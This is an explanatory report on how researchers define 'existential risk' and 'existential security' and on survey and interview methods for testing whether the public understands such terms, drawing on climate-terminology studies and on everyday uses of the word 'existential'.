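# How the public understands "existential risk" and "existential security"

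## What researchers mean by the terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Existential security, a newer term, is a condition in which total existential risk is low and stays low. Both terms belong to a small academic field with roots in philosophy at Oxford, and its vocabulary has since reached a wider public. Cremer and Kemp (2024) note in *Democratising Risk* that the field's ideas have entered reports by the UN Secretary-General, and that Boris Johnson cited one of its main authors while he was British prime minister. Speeches and headlines have little room for definitions, so most people have to infer what the terms mean. Judging how well they do requires knowing the intended meanings, which are not obvious from the words alone.

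### Existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the first attempt to formalise the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts dangers by scope and intensity. A personal danger affects one person, a local one affects a group or a country, and a global one affects everybody. Victims can recover from an endurable danger, or at least cope with it, while a terminal one kills or permanently cripples them. A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Their bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition therefore includes both extinction and futures in which people survive, perhaps for a very long time, but permanently lose most of their potential.

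A decade later, Bostrom (2013) revised the definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. The new version, quoted by Cremer and Kemp, covers threats of "premature extinction" or of the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains the need for "premature" in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Physics guarantees that humanity will end some day, and an ending at the last possible moment is not a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision. The word "desirable" makes the definition depend on a value judgment, and much of the later disagreement is about that word.

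Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, a book for general readers, shortened all this to risks that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This covers extinction without naming it, because an extinct species has no potential left. Ord also includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an unrecoverable dystopia, but he leaves out new dark ages, however terrible, if humanity could emerge from them. The word "humanity" does not imply that only humans matter. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord's caution that he does not mean to exclude other animals, the environment or the successors of *Homo sapiens*.

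What "potential" amounts to is harder to pin down. One could equate it with the best future still possible, but Greaves shows why that fails. Imagine a worldwide dictatorship with a 1 percent chance of overthrow. The best future is still possible, so potential in this sense has not dropped, and yet the takeover looks like exactly the kind of event the term is for. Her remedy is expected value: multiply the value of each possible future by its probability and add up the results. An event is then an existential catastrophe if it permanently removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, or roughly if

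E(now) − E(after the event) > α × [E(now) − E(after immediate, painless extinction)]

where E is expected value and α is the "large fraction". Greaves finds 90 percent natural and 50 percent also reasonable, so the concept has a soft edge even on paper. "After the event" has a causal meaning here. To learn that a tyranny is permanent would be dreadful news, but the catastrophe itself happened earlier, when the tyrants took over.

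Existential risk is the risk of an existential catastrophe. Extinction risk is narrower, covering only the end of the human species. Global catastrophic risk is wider, covering very great harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity could recover. Cremer and Kemp observe that published definitions vary but tend to require a large loss of life, such as a tenth of the world's population, and that most include the Black Death. Every existential risk is a global catastrophic risk, but the reverse is not true. "The end of the world" is also a poor synonym for existential catastrophe. *Existential catastrophe*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with evidence and reason), notes that the phrase generally means a collapse of civilisation, which might be neither global nor final.

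Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The word often appears alongside these terms, but a person can fear extinction purely for the sake of people alive today.

### Existential security

Ord describes existential security as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". The second half of the phrase carries most of the weight, as some arithmetic makes clear. *What is existential security*, a forum post that collects Ord's passages on the subject, reproduces his example. If humanity cut existential risk to 1 percent per century and held it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average, which is about 5 percent of the time it has already survived. Now let the risk shrink by a tenth every century, from 1 percent to 0.9 to 0.81 and so on. The chance of surviving every century is

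(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 0.905

and it stays above 90 percent however many centuries follow. The post adds a route that Ord does not mention. A risk that never falls can also be safe enough if it is tiny: one in 100 trillion per year, over a trillion years, comes to about 1 percent in total.

Existential security is thus a property of the whole future, and a calm decade does not amount to it. It does not require zero risk either, which Ord calls an impossible target and perhaps a counterproductive one. He makes it the first stage of a strategy for humanity. The second is a "Long Reflection", an extended collective discussion of what humanity's potential really is, and the third is to achieve that potential. (Nathan Sears, a scholar of security policy, gave the same two words a related but different meaning soon after Ord's book appeared.)

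### Four test cases

Under all of these definitions, human extinction in the next century would be an existential catastrophe, unless perhaps other intelligent and sentient beings took humanity's place and flourished. In that case, Greaves argues, the loss of the species need not be catastrophic from an impartial point of view. She also notes that some theories of population ethics don't clearly imply that extinction would be very bad, and that some writers think animals would gain more from it than people would lose. Cremer and Kemp cite research finding that laypeople's judgments of extinction depend heavily on how the survey question is framed.

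A war that killed 99 percent of people would leave some 80 million alive. It would be the worst event in recorded history, but if the survivors rebuilt, it would not be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom classes a conventional world war, and even a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years, as endurable risks because humanity could eventually recover. In such cases, the technical sense of the term probably departs furthest from what an ordinary listener would expect.

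The war in this case would count as an existential catastrophe if civilisation never recovered, and recovery from a real war is not guaranteed. Bostrom doubts that civilisation would be certain to rise again once earlier generations had used up the coal, oil and minerals that are easy to reach. On Greaves's approach, the war could count even if the survivors did rebuild, provided their chances had been poor at the outset. The recovery would then be a second event, as large a piece of good luck as the war was a disaster. Cremer and Kemp think the boundary is hazy, since no one knows enough about societies to say which global disasters would permanently alter humanity's course.

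A permanent worldwide tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies in it. Bostrom's categories include a stable, repressive world regime that achieves only a small part of what was possible, and Ord describes "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". Such a regime differs from the ten-year Reich only in duration, and people might suffer equally under both.

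In the last case, humanity survives, perhaps in comfort, but never leaves the solar system. Researchers disagree about whether this is an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp read Bostrom's definition as including it, because in his 2013 article he treats any future short of "technological maturity" as a failure. The term means roughly the greatest productive power and control over nature that is feasible. Ord's wording doesn't settle the question. He writes that the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, long enough to end disease and poverty, while settling other worlds might give humanity trillions. Whether the shorter future counts as a catastrophe depends on how much value the longer one would hold. Greaves also doubts that never leaving involves any event that could be called a catastrophe. People might see the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet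 as an enormous gain without seeing its absence as a catastrophe, although an event that made settlement far less likely could still qualify.

### Four kinds of misunderstanding

With definitions this intricate, "the public misunderstands the term" can describe several quite different situations.

Some people do not know the term "existential security", which is different from misunderstanding it. *What is existential security* describes a web search for the phrase together with "existential risk" in February 2020, a month before Ord's book came out. The first two pages of results included only one really relevant item, a 2018 podcast interview with the philosopher William MacAskill. Hardly anyone, even among specialists, could have known the term in Ord's sense at that date.

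Others know the word "existential" but take it to refer to existentialism, a philosophical tradition concerned with individual freedom and the meaning of a life. Zendy, an online research library, lists "existentialism" first among the subjects of Bostrom's 2013 article, ahead of sustainability and risk analysis, although the article is about threats to the entire future of humanity. The label illustrates the mistake but doesn't show how often people make it, and software may well have assigned it.

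People can also have the right general idea of existential risk but define it too narrowly or too broadly. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and Cremer and Kemp complain that the media repeatedly report this as the chance of extinction. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that Ord advises, seems to have made a similar mistake when it introduced its interview with him, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, with "a 1 in 6 chance of being extinguished this century". The phrase could mean that humanity's future is extinguished, which would be correct, but most readers will picture everyone dying. A definition that counted the 99 percent war as an existential catastrophe would be too broad.

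Some people understand the concept of extinction but disagree that it would be a disaster. Bostrom mentions the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose supporters hope that people will stop having children. A clearer explanation of extinction would not change their view. Bostrom grants that if it really were better not to exist, ending humanity this way should not count as an existential disaster.

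### Whether the definition is neutral

That concession makes it harder to tell whether someone has drawn the boundary in the wrong place or disagrees about what is valuable. If an outcome counts as a catastrophe only because something worth having is lost, two people can share the definition, know the same facts and still classify cases differently. Cremer and Kemp, who first posted their paper in December 2021, based a general criticism on this point. They argue that the standard definitions rest on three moral commitments: that the best future contains the greatest total well-being, that moving beyond human biology has value, and that the distant future can outweigh the present. They expect many people to find it absurd that these commitments put a billion years of sustainable, equal and technologically modest human life in the same class as nuclear extinction.

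They argue that Ord's more abstract wording has the same problem. He counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as a loss of potential, but someone who prizes virtue, freedom or equality may see no reason to abhor a future without industry. The sequence is also a problem. Humanity is supposed to reach existential security before working out its potential in the Long Reflection, but it cannot tell whether its potential is safe until it knows what that potential is.

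If this is right, a lay person who refuses to call an Earth-bound future a catastrophe is not necessarily confused. Cremer and Kemp also claim that the underlying values are rare, but their evidence for this is weaker. They cite a survey in which 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, which includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90 percent of the 760 respondents were men. Neither survey sampled the general public, and Cremer and Kemp themselves call for more research on what people want from the far future.

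A commenter on *Democratising Risk*, the forum post that announced the paper, answered that a future without industry would be abhorrent because 48.6 percent of infants and children would die. Another participant replied that some moral codes would tolerate such a future and others would not, which was the paper's point. The objection makes the pre-industrial example much less attractive, but it cannot show that the definition is free of values.

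Greaves was not responding to Cremer and Kemp but offers a better reply, which is to accept the values and defend them. The concept is meant to pick out extraordinarily bad events. The only existing definition without evaluative terms, premature extinction, leaves out permanent tyranny, which even many people who are unsure about extinction would want to include. Neutral wording would not end the argument either, because people would agree on which events the term covers but still disagree about how bad those events are. Cremer and Kemp concede part of this when they allow that almost no one would want some futures, such as a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike would remove many plausibly good options.

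The reply justifies having an evaluative concept, but it gives much less support to Bostrom's version of it, since nothing in Greaves's argument requires technological maturity to be the measure of a good future. The four cases therefore count differently in a test of public understanding. A respondent who thinks "existential risk" refers to a personal crisis of meaning has misread the term whatever their values, and so has one who takes Ord's one in six to be the odds of extinction. But a respondent who doesn't mind if humanity never leaves the solar system may understand the term fully and just not share Bostrom's values.

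## How to find out what a term means to people

Researchers have to learn what people think a term means before anyone explains it, so that they can tell a misunderstanding from a disagreement. Specialists are badly placed to guess. *Informing public perceptions about climate change* (Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin, 2017) gives the example of the "100-year flood". To an engineer, this is a flood with a 1 percent chance of happening in any given year, but other people tend to think it means a flood that happens at fairly regular intervals. Because the words are familiar to both groups, neither has much reason to notice the misunderstanding.

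Interviews can show the different ways people interpret a term, surveys can estimate how common each interpretation is, and rating scales measure how people feel about the term. The best-documented examples come from climate jargon. They illustrate these methods and show how people misread technical language in general, but they are not direct evidence of how people understand "existential risk".

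### Interviews

A mental model is the set of beliefs a person already has and uses to interpret a new word or message. *Assessing what to address in science communication* (Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom, 2013) describes a four-step procedure based on mental models. Researchers first read the literature and consult experts to work out what people need to know. They then interview members of the audience, and survey a larger number, to learn what people already believe and which words they use. Next they write a message that fills the gaps, and finally they test it in a randomised trial, where chance decides who receives it. The interviews in the second step show what a term means to people.

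Interviewers start with broad questions and save specific ones, including requests to define the experts' terms, until people have run out of things to say. In the early 1990s, interviewers opened with little more than "tell us about climate change". People talked about the ozone hole and aerosol cans but rarely about energy use, which showed that they were confusing climate change with ozone depletion. Later interviews about smart electricity meters began by asking what people had heard about them. Many expected the meters to give advice on individual appliances, whereas the utility companies mainly wanted to charge more at peak hours. An early question about peak prices would have revealed this purpose and corrected the misconception before anyone recorded it.

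Interviewers also have to wait silently while a person searches for a word, and let mistakes go uncorrected. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom find that experts on the subject struggle with this more than other interviewers do. They also advise against focus groups for this purpose, because people in a group hold back beliefs that the others don't seem to share. Someone who thought "existential" had to do with the meaning of life might well say nothing after hearing another participant mention asteroids.

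### What the climate interviews found

Bruine de Bruin, Rabinovich and colleagues (2021), in *Public Understanding of Climate Change Terms*, applied the method to eight terms from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science. They interviewed 20 US residents aged 19 to 74 with differing views on climate change, five of them without a college degree. Each person saw a term alone, said what it meant and rated how easy it was to understand, from 1 (not easy at all) to 5 (very easy). They then read a sentence containing the term and rated that too.

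"Mitigation" was the hardest term, with an average of 2.48. Climate scientists use it for action to limit climate change, mainly by cutting emissions. Seven of the 20 participants could not describe it. Others confused it with "mediation", and one described a third party stepping into an argument. Another spoke of keeping costs down and avoiding a lawsuit. Ignon adds in *Climate change challenge*, the university's news account of the study, that more than half of the participants connected the word with law or insurance.

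People also misunderstood terms that they found easy. "Adaptation" scored 4.25 and nobody expressed uncertainty about it, but two people mentioned books made into films, and many saw it as a natural part of life that involved no deliberate decision. Thirteen people took the "development" in "sustainable development" to mean housing and infrastructure. Eight thought "unprecedented" meant "unexpected" or "unknown". "Abrupt change" had the highest score, 4.65, and 18 people correctly said that it meant a quick or sudden change, but only one of them related it to climate or weather. According to Ignon, participants were surprised to learn that an abrupt change in the climate can take centuries.

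An ease rating, then, mostly measures how confident people are. It picks up those who are stuck, as many were with "mitigation", but misses those who are happy with a wrong meaning. Seeing the term in a sentence didn't reliably correct them. The sentences made the hardest terms easier to understand but the easiest terms harder, probably because the sentences were long and wordy.

Wege, Bruine de Bruin and Kause (2024), in *Public understanding of climate change terminology in Germany*, repeated the study with 24 people and German versions of the terms. They thought Germans might do better, partly because they worry more about climate change. Twenty participants came from an online recruitment platform and four from websites sceptical of science. Eighteen had university degrees. Each read a term aloud, said whether it was familiar, explained it and rated it, and then did much the same with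 a sentence from a German climate report.

All 24 people had heard the German term for "carbon neutral", which means that removals of carbon dioxide balance emissions, but eight of them thought it meant emitting no carbon dioxide. Their familiarity with the term may have made the mistake harder to notice.

Other results depended on the language. One German took *beispiellos*, the word for "unprecedented", to mean "exemplary", because *Beispiel* means "example". An English speaker would be unlikely to make that mistake. "Mitigation" scored much better in German than in the United States, at 4.04, and everybody related it to the climate. However, the German version used a more ordinary word and specified what was being mitigated, either climate change or greenhouse gas emissions. The study cannot show which of these changes helped, or whether the participants themselves were different. In both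 countries, though, people tended to borrow a term's meaning from a more familiar setting.

Some unexpected answers were at least partly disagreement with a claim rather than misreadings. Six Germans objected that the present change in climate was not unprecedented because the climate had often changed before, although some of them may have had a longer period in mind than the scientists did. Counting them as "confused", along with the people who took "mitigation" for "mediation", would hide the difference between disagreement and misunderstanding, which matters for deciding what to do about a term.

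### What 20 interviews can detect

Suppose that a share p of the population holds a particular misreading and would voice it in an interview. One randomly chosen person fails to voice it with probability 1 − p. All 20 fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself 20 times, so the chance of hearing the misreading at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^20

If 20 percent of people would voice a misreading, the chance of hearing it at least once in 20 interviews is about 99 percent. The chance falls to 64 percent if 5 percent would voice it, and to 18 percent if only 1 percent would. *Sample size for pre-tests of questionnaires* (Perneger, Courvoisier and colleagues, 2014) gives these probabilities for several sample sizes. The paper is about faulty survey questions, but the arithmetic is the same.

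| Share of people who would voice the misreading | 10 interviews | 20 interviews | 30 interviews | 50 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 26% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 79% | 92% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | 96% | over 99% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Perneger and colleagues recommend interviewing 30 people by default. They also calculate that if none of 20 people shows a problem, as many as 14 percent of the population could still have it, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. If 5 percent of people share a misreading, a researcher who wants to hear it twice before taking it seriously needs 58 interviews to have an 80 percent chance of that.

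"Would voice it" is a demanding condition. Blair and Conrad (2011), in *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, separate how often a problem occurs (p) from the chance that someone notices it when it does (d), which changes the formula to

1 − (1 − d × p)^n

where n is the number of interviews. If 5 percent of people hold a misreading but only 40 percent of them let it show, the chance of catching it in 20 interviews drops from 64 to 33 percent. Blair and Conrad point out that people who fail to understand a question tend to get stuck, which is easy to see, while people who misunderstand it just answer. They imagine a survey that asks "Do you own a car?" and means to include small trucks. A truck owner who takes "car" more narrowly says no, and neither the owner nor the interviewer has any sign that something went wrong.

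Asking for a definition brings out a gross error such as mediation, but is much worse at finding errors about where a concept stops. Someone who thinks only of extinction and someone who would include a permanent tyranny could both naturally define existential risk as "a threat to humanity's existence". To separate them, the interviewer has to describe a case, such as a worldwide dictatorship that never ends, and ask whether the term covers it. That question gives away part of the technical meaning, so it belongs at the end of the interview.

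Interviewers often stop when they no longer hear anything new, a point known as saturation. In the American study, 88 percent of the themes had come up by the tenth interview, and no new ones appeared after the seventeenth. In the German study, 93 percent had come up by the tenth, and no new ones appeared after the eighteenth. This is good evidence that the interviews captured the common readings, but much weaker evidence that they captured the rare ones. The American study had only three interviews left after the seventeenth, and a misreading that 5 percent of people would voice has an 86 percent chance of not coming up in three interviews.

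Hearing a misreading once doesn't show how common it is either. A reading that only 1 percent of people would voice still turns up in nearly one in five studies of 20 people, and one that 20 percent would voice turns up in almost all of them. Seven of the 20 Americans could not describe mitigation. Even if the 20 had been a random sample, that count would be compatible with anything from about 15 to 59 percent of the population. In fact, the researchers deliberately sought a range of opinions on climate change, which improves the odds of meeting an unusual reading but makes the counts a poorer guide to the public. In a free conversation, a person who never mentions an idea may also still hold it. Both research teams attach a warning to their counts and call for larger surveys to find out how often each misreading occurs.

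### Open-ended questions and coding

Survey questions can give people information about the term being studied, a problem that interviews largely avoid. *Investing in a good pair of wellies* (Harcourt, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about a set of British interviews. One question asked people for three words or phrases that came to mind when they thought about climate change adaptation. A list of possible answers would have shown them what sort of thing adaptation was supposed to be.

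The same is true of a survey item such as "Does existential risk mean (a) a crisis of personal identity or (b) a threat to humanity's survival?" Many people who had never thought about the term would pick (b), because it is the sensible choice in a survey about humanity's future. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom prefer true-or-false statements to multiple-choice questions because the statements give fewer clues, but people who see false statements repeatedly may later remember them as true.

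An open-ended question, which people answer in their own words, avoids most of these clues and can go to thousands of respondents. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people in the UK to name, without prompting, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Because the question says "human extinction" outright, it is about the subject rather than the term. A question about the term would be more like "What do you think 'existential risk' means?" The drawback of open-ended survey questions is that no interviewer can follow up. If someone types "the end of us all", nobody can ask whether that includes a collapse with survivors.

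Researchers turn such answers into numbers by sorting them into categories, which is called coding. They write a rule for what belongs in each category. Some categories come from the experts' definition, and researchers add others when respondents raise something unexpected. Two or more people practise on material from outside the study and then code the real answers independently. If the coders keep confusing two categories, the researchers can merge those categories. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom regard 70 percent agreement between coders as relatively good for a complicated scheme.

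Raw agreement can flatter the coders, however. Imagine 100 definitions of existential risk that two coders sort into "extinction" and "anything else". They agree on 90, but each of them puts 80 of the 100 under "extinction". Two people who sorted at random in those proportions would agree 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

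Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Wege and colleagues report a kappa of 0.87, which indicates high agreement between their two coders. But they calculated it from only four of their 24 interviews, after the coders had discussed their initial disagreements, so it is better evidence that the coders could reach agreement than that they agreed at first. Even perfect agreement would not make the categories right, because if the rules counted every mention of "the end of the world" as extinction, two careful coders would consistently make the same mistake.

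### False claims of familiarity

People often say they have heard of something when they have not. Most of them probably find the phrase vaguely familiar and would rather not look ignorant. A survey that only asks "Have you heard of existential security?" will therefore overestimate how many people have. The usual check is to list the term among unrelated ones, including a few that nobody, or almost nobody, could know.

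Researchers used several such checks in April 2022, when they asked 6,130 people in the United States whether they had heard of "effective altruism". They listed the phrase among 19 other terms to avoid hinting at the survey's topic. One of these was "gastronomic realism", a term so obscure that hardly anyone could have come across it. The researchers left invented terms off this first list because they worried that trick questions would make people suspicious and lead them to search for the terms online. At the end of the survey, they included a list of made-up people. About 95 percent of respondents correctly said that they had heard of none of them, and some of the rest may have been thinking of real people with similar names.

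Respondents who ticked "effective altruism" also had to explain it, and the researchers judged the explanations by two standards. An estimated 6.7 percent of US adults met the looser standard, which required a broadly accurate answer, and 2.6 percent met the stricter one, which required details people would be unlikely to guess. Most people who said they knew the phrase met neither standard.

Even under the strict standard, some people passed who probably should have failed. Only 2.8 percent of the whole sample claimed to know gastronomic realism, but 10.4 percent of those with the most convincing explanations of effective altruism did, even after the researchers removed everyone who claimed to recognise an invented person. The most likely explanation is that some respondents looked up the definition before writing it down. Many others gave a decent definition by combining the ordinary meanings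 of "effective" and "altruism", and some said they had done this.

Such guesses make it harder to measure familiarity with a term, but they are useful for studying how people interpret it. Most people who heard "existential security" in a speech would not know the term and would guess its meaning from the two words. A survey about meaning should therefore include people who guess, but analyse their answers separately from those of people who already knew the term. Answers copied from a search engine distort the results of both kinds of study.

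### Rating scales and the three-group design

Much of the public research on names for this field has measured how much people like them. In one experiment, Rethink Priorities randomly divided about 2,100 US adults into three groups. One group of 690 saw only names, such as "Existential Security". A second, of 696, saw only descriptions of what the names stood for, and a third, of 710, saw both. Everyone rated what they saw on a seven-point scale from "Dislike a great deal" to "Like a great deal". Rethink Priorities told the first group that they didn't need to have heard of the terms, and asked them to judge by the names alone without looking anything up.

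Suppose a city plans to insulate the homes of people who cannot afford heating, and wants to call the scheme "Thermal Equity". The group shown only the name rates the scheme 4.1 out of 7, the group shown only the description rates it 5.8, and the group shown both rates it 5.3. People like the plan, but adding the name lowers the score by half a point, even when they know what the name stands for. Without the description, the score is another 1.2 points lower. Because people were assigned to groups at random, differences between the groups beyond random variation must come from what each group saw.

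None of this shows what people thought "Thermal Equity" was. One person may have thought it meant shares in an energy company, another may have thought it was a law about hot workplaces, and a third may have guessed correctly, yet all three could have chosen 4. Someone who likes the stock market might have chosen 6 because they thought it meant shares. The name scored higher with its description, but that doesn't prove that people misread the name alone. The description could have corrected a wrong idea, explained a name they had no idea about, or just made the scheme sound kinder.

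The real experiment has the same gap. Rethink Priorities found that people rated most of its terms more neutrally when the terms appeared alone, and suggested that people may not have known what the terms meant. That is plausible, but someone who understood a term and had no feelings about it could also rate it neutrally. People can also misunderstand a term and have a strong opinion of it. If "existential security" made someone think of a counselling service, they might like the name very much.

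The choice of descriptions matters too. Rethink Priorities used the same description for "Existential Risk Reduction" and "Global Catastrophic Risk Reduction", and people who saw names with descriptions got one name or the other at random, which isolates the effect of the name. The description of "Existential Security" left out asteroid impacts and added that the risk to humanity "is and remains very low". If people like that name with its description more or less than the other two, the difference could come from the name or the description.

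### Comparing the ratings

Each person in the experiment rated several items, which makes the judgments partly comparative. A plain name may seem more attractive beside an obscure one than beside a vivid one. Rethink Priorities acknowledges this and explains that asking everyone about everything gives more precise comparisons for less money, but that outside a survey people usually encounter one name at a time. Showing each person only one name would better predict how many would join a movement called X rather than Y. The groups also rated different numbers of items. People who saw descriptions rated only five, while those who saw names alone rated a longer list, so part of the difference between their scores could come from which other items they rated.

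Averages on a seven-point scale are also hard to interpret. A reader asked Rethink Priorities whether the gap between 5.1 and 5.9 was large, noting that it would be huge if nearly everyone answered 5 or 6 but modest if answers covered the whole scale. One solution is to report the "probability of superiority", the chance that a person rates one item above another. Ties commonly count as half, so 50 percent means each item is equally likely to be rated above the other. In one comparison, "AI safety" averaged 6.00 and "effective giving" 5.65, which corresponded to a 61 percent probability of superiority for "AI safety".

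The probability of superiority can differ even when the gap between averages is the same. Suppose ten people rate two names for a library scheme, "Open Shelf" and "City Reads". If all ten give "Open Shelf" a 5 and "City Reads" a 4, the gap is one point and the probability of superiority is 100 percent. Now suppose four people give "Open Shelf" a 7 and "City Reads" a 3, while the other six give them 4 and 5. The averages are 5.2 and 4.2, so the four people's strong preference still gives "Open Shelf" a one-point lead, but its probability of superiority is only 40 percent because the other six prefer "City Reads".

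Both figures still describe preferences. To connect preference with meaning, researchers could ask people to explain a name in their own words before rating it, then compare the ratings of those who understood it with the ratings of those who did not. To learn whether a clearer wording would help, they would need to assign different wordings at random. Reinsberg, Wallot and colleagues (2025) later did this with the climate terms in *How the phrasing of climate change terminology impacts people's understanding*.

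## What "existential" means in ordinary speech

"Risk" is a familiar word, so people who guess the meaning of "existential risk" from uses they know better, as many did with the climate terms, will mostly be guessing what "existential" means. Dictionaries don't narrow that down much. Dictionary.com's entry for *existential* begins with "of or relating to existence", which fits a threat to humanity and a midlife crisis equally well. News stories and speeches are a better guide to what listeners may have picked up, although they show only how writers and politicians use the word.

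### The senses in use

An "existential crisis" is traditionally a period of anxiety about purpose, identity or the meaning of life. The adjective is much older than the phrase and long meant little more than "having to do with existence". Merriam-Webster's *Existential* traces part of the modern word to Danish and German, the languages of Søren Kierkegaard and several later existentialists. In 2019, the film *Toy Story 4* brought the idea of a crisis of purpose to a very large audience. In it, a child turns a plastic spork into a toy called Forky, who is convinced he is rubbish and has to learn what he is for. The director, Josh Cooley, told Dictionary.com for *From existential threats to existential choices* (2019) that audiences respond to Forky because everybody sometimes asks, "What is my purpose in life?"

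In political and business news, the word more often concerns whether something will continue to exist. Mark Zuckerberg used it in 2019 to describe a proposal to break up his company, Facebook. Another Dictionary.com page, also titled *existential*, quotes a news sentence about whether Britain's Conservative party faces an existential threat, and Merriam-Webster's *existential* quotes one from April 2026 that applies the phrase to a war and the regime in Iran. A party, company or regime can end while most of the people in it live on. *The Existential Threat of Existential Threat Rhetoric* (Foster, 2019) makes the same point about countries, noting that Yugoslavia no longer exists but Croatia, Serbia and its other successors do.

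Politicians also apply this sense to humanity. In the 2020 vice-presidential debate, Kamala Harris called climate change "an existential threat to us as human beings". This is the everyday use closest to the researchers' definition, but it is still about whether people will go on existing, and it doesn't suggest that a permanent tyranny with billions of survivors would count as existential.

Speakers usually name what is threatened. In *Runner-up Word of the Year* (2019), Eric Holdeman, who writes about emergency management, recalls first hearing "existential threat" in discussions of climate change, where it meant a threat to human existence. He later heard it in politics, followed by the name of the thing threatened, which might be the "United States Constitution". If a speaker doesn't name anything, listeners may not know what is threatened. The Spectator's *Existential threat* (2015)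 quotes a newspaper phrase about "the existential threat of global warming" and asks whose existence is meant.

"Existential risk" has the same gap. Researchers use it to mean a risk to humanity, but the term does not mention humanity, and at least one popular magazine has applied it to trees. Candid Camera's *Roll Over Kierkegaard, It's All 'Existential'* (2022), a Peter Funt column first published in *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that *Scientific American* declared that wildfires were putting giant sequoias at "existential risk".

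Some uses of "existential" fall between the meanings of purpose and survival. The linguist Edwin Battistella, in Oxford University Press' *Can a word have an existential crisis?* (2024), collects *New York Times* headlines such as "Iowa Faces an Existential Crisis" and "Baseball's Existential Crisis". Iowa is not expected to disappear, and he reads the headlines as stories about identity. Battistella adds that when Joe Biden called climate change "a global, existential crisis", the phrase could have covered both identity and survival, which may be how the newer meaning arose.

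People seem to use "existential crisis" for problems of purpose and identity, and "existential threat" for dangers to survival, but not consistently. For example, to illustrate "existential threat" in the 1960s, Merriam-Webster's *Trending* (2020) quotes a minister in a 1967 Florida newspaper who was talking about "existence and its meaning" for women entering their thirties.

Other writers use "existential" mainly to sound urgent. Grammarphobia's *An existential question* (2015) found "existential struggle" in stories about jazz, shipping and parenting, and noted that standard dictionaries did not yet record the use. It is hard to tell how many such examples are pure emphasis. Yahoo's headline "French dressing faces an existential crisis" could pass for emphasis, but it is a joke about identity that relies on the older meaning. Funt explains that the US Food and Drug Administration was scrapping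 its official definition of French dressing.

An existential threat could also be a threat that exists. Foster, a professor at the National Defense University in Washington, argues for this reading because existentialists held that existence comes before essence. The Spectator's columnist rejects it but sees why the grammar might suggest it. An Islamist threat is not a threat to Islamists, so "existential threat" is an odd way of saying "threat to existence". Neither writer quotes anyone who understood the phrase this way, and Foster accepts that the politicians he criticises seem to mean a threat to existence. This reading therefore has no documented lay use, although someone new to the phrase could guess it.

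### What people say when researchers ask

Those examples come mostly from journalists and politicians. The largest study of how other people understand the word is *Meanings of "the existential" in a Secular Country* (Hvidt, Assing Hvidt and La Cour, 2022). It describes a 2018 questionnaire that asked 1,106 Danes what they personally associated with "the existential". The respondents varied in age, gender, education and region.

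The researchers then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups answers that tend to go together. For example, if people who associate the word with prayer also tend to associate it with God, whether or not they associate it with choosing a career, the method would group prayer with God and leave out career. The Danish answers formed three groups: essential meanings of life, spirituality or religiosity, and existential thinking.

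None of the three groups is about the survival of a country or a species. That fits the idea that the word first brings private questions to mind, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Factor analysis can only sort the associations that a questionnaire covers, and researchers who study religion and health have no particular reason to ask about extinction. The analysis also groups answers rather than people. One person can make all three kinds of association, so it cannot show what share of Danes think of religion first. The label "existential thinking" also uses the word it is supposed to explain.

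Hvidt and his co-authors conclude that "the existential" works well, at least in Europe, as an umbrella term for secular, spiritual and religious concerns. But *Introduktion* (Hvidt, Viftrup and Nissen, 2023) reports the criticism that the concept covers nearly every aspect of life and could become an empty container. It also describes an earlier Danish study of the related word "spirituality", which found six meanings, some contradictory, and advised against using the word without explaining it. A term this broad may suit a hospital chaplain, who can let patients decide what it covers, but it is much less helpful to someone trying to work out what an existential risk is.

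Interviews can reveal hesitation that a questionnaire would miss. For *To Talk or not to Talk About Existential Questions* (2024), Bäckersten, Nyblom and colleagues interviewed 15 people aged 44 to 96 in western Sweden, some with fatal cancer and others living in a nursing home. The interviewers first asked, "How do you describe existential questions?", without any explanation, and gave people time to think. Few answered directly. Some said at first that they did not understand the word, and others found the question so broad that they did not know where to start.

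Most of them then worked out an answer about life as a whole. One person described "My moment on earth, what I prioritize and how I live my life". Many talked about family, lost friends or faith. People also mentioned death, as the end of a person's own life or, for some, as a passage to something beyond it.

Bäckersten and colleagues don't say how many people were stuck at first. Hesitation may be more common outside this group, because people baffled by the word had less reason to volunteer for an interview about existential questions. The answers may also be unusually personal, since serious illness and old age give people reason to think about death and what their lives have meant.

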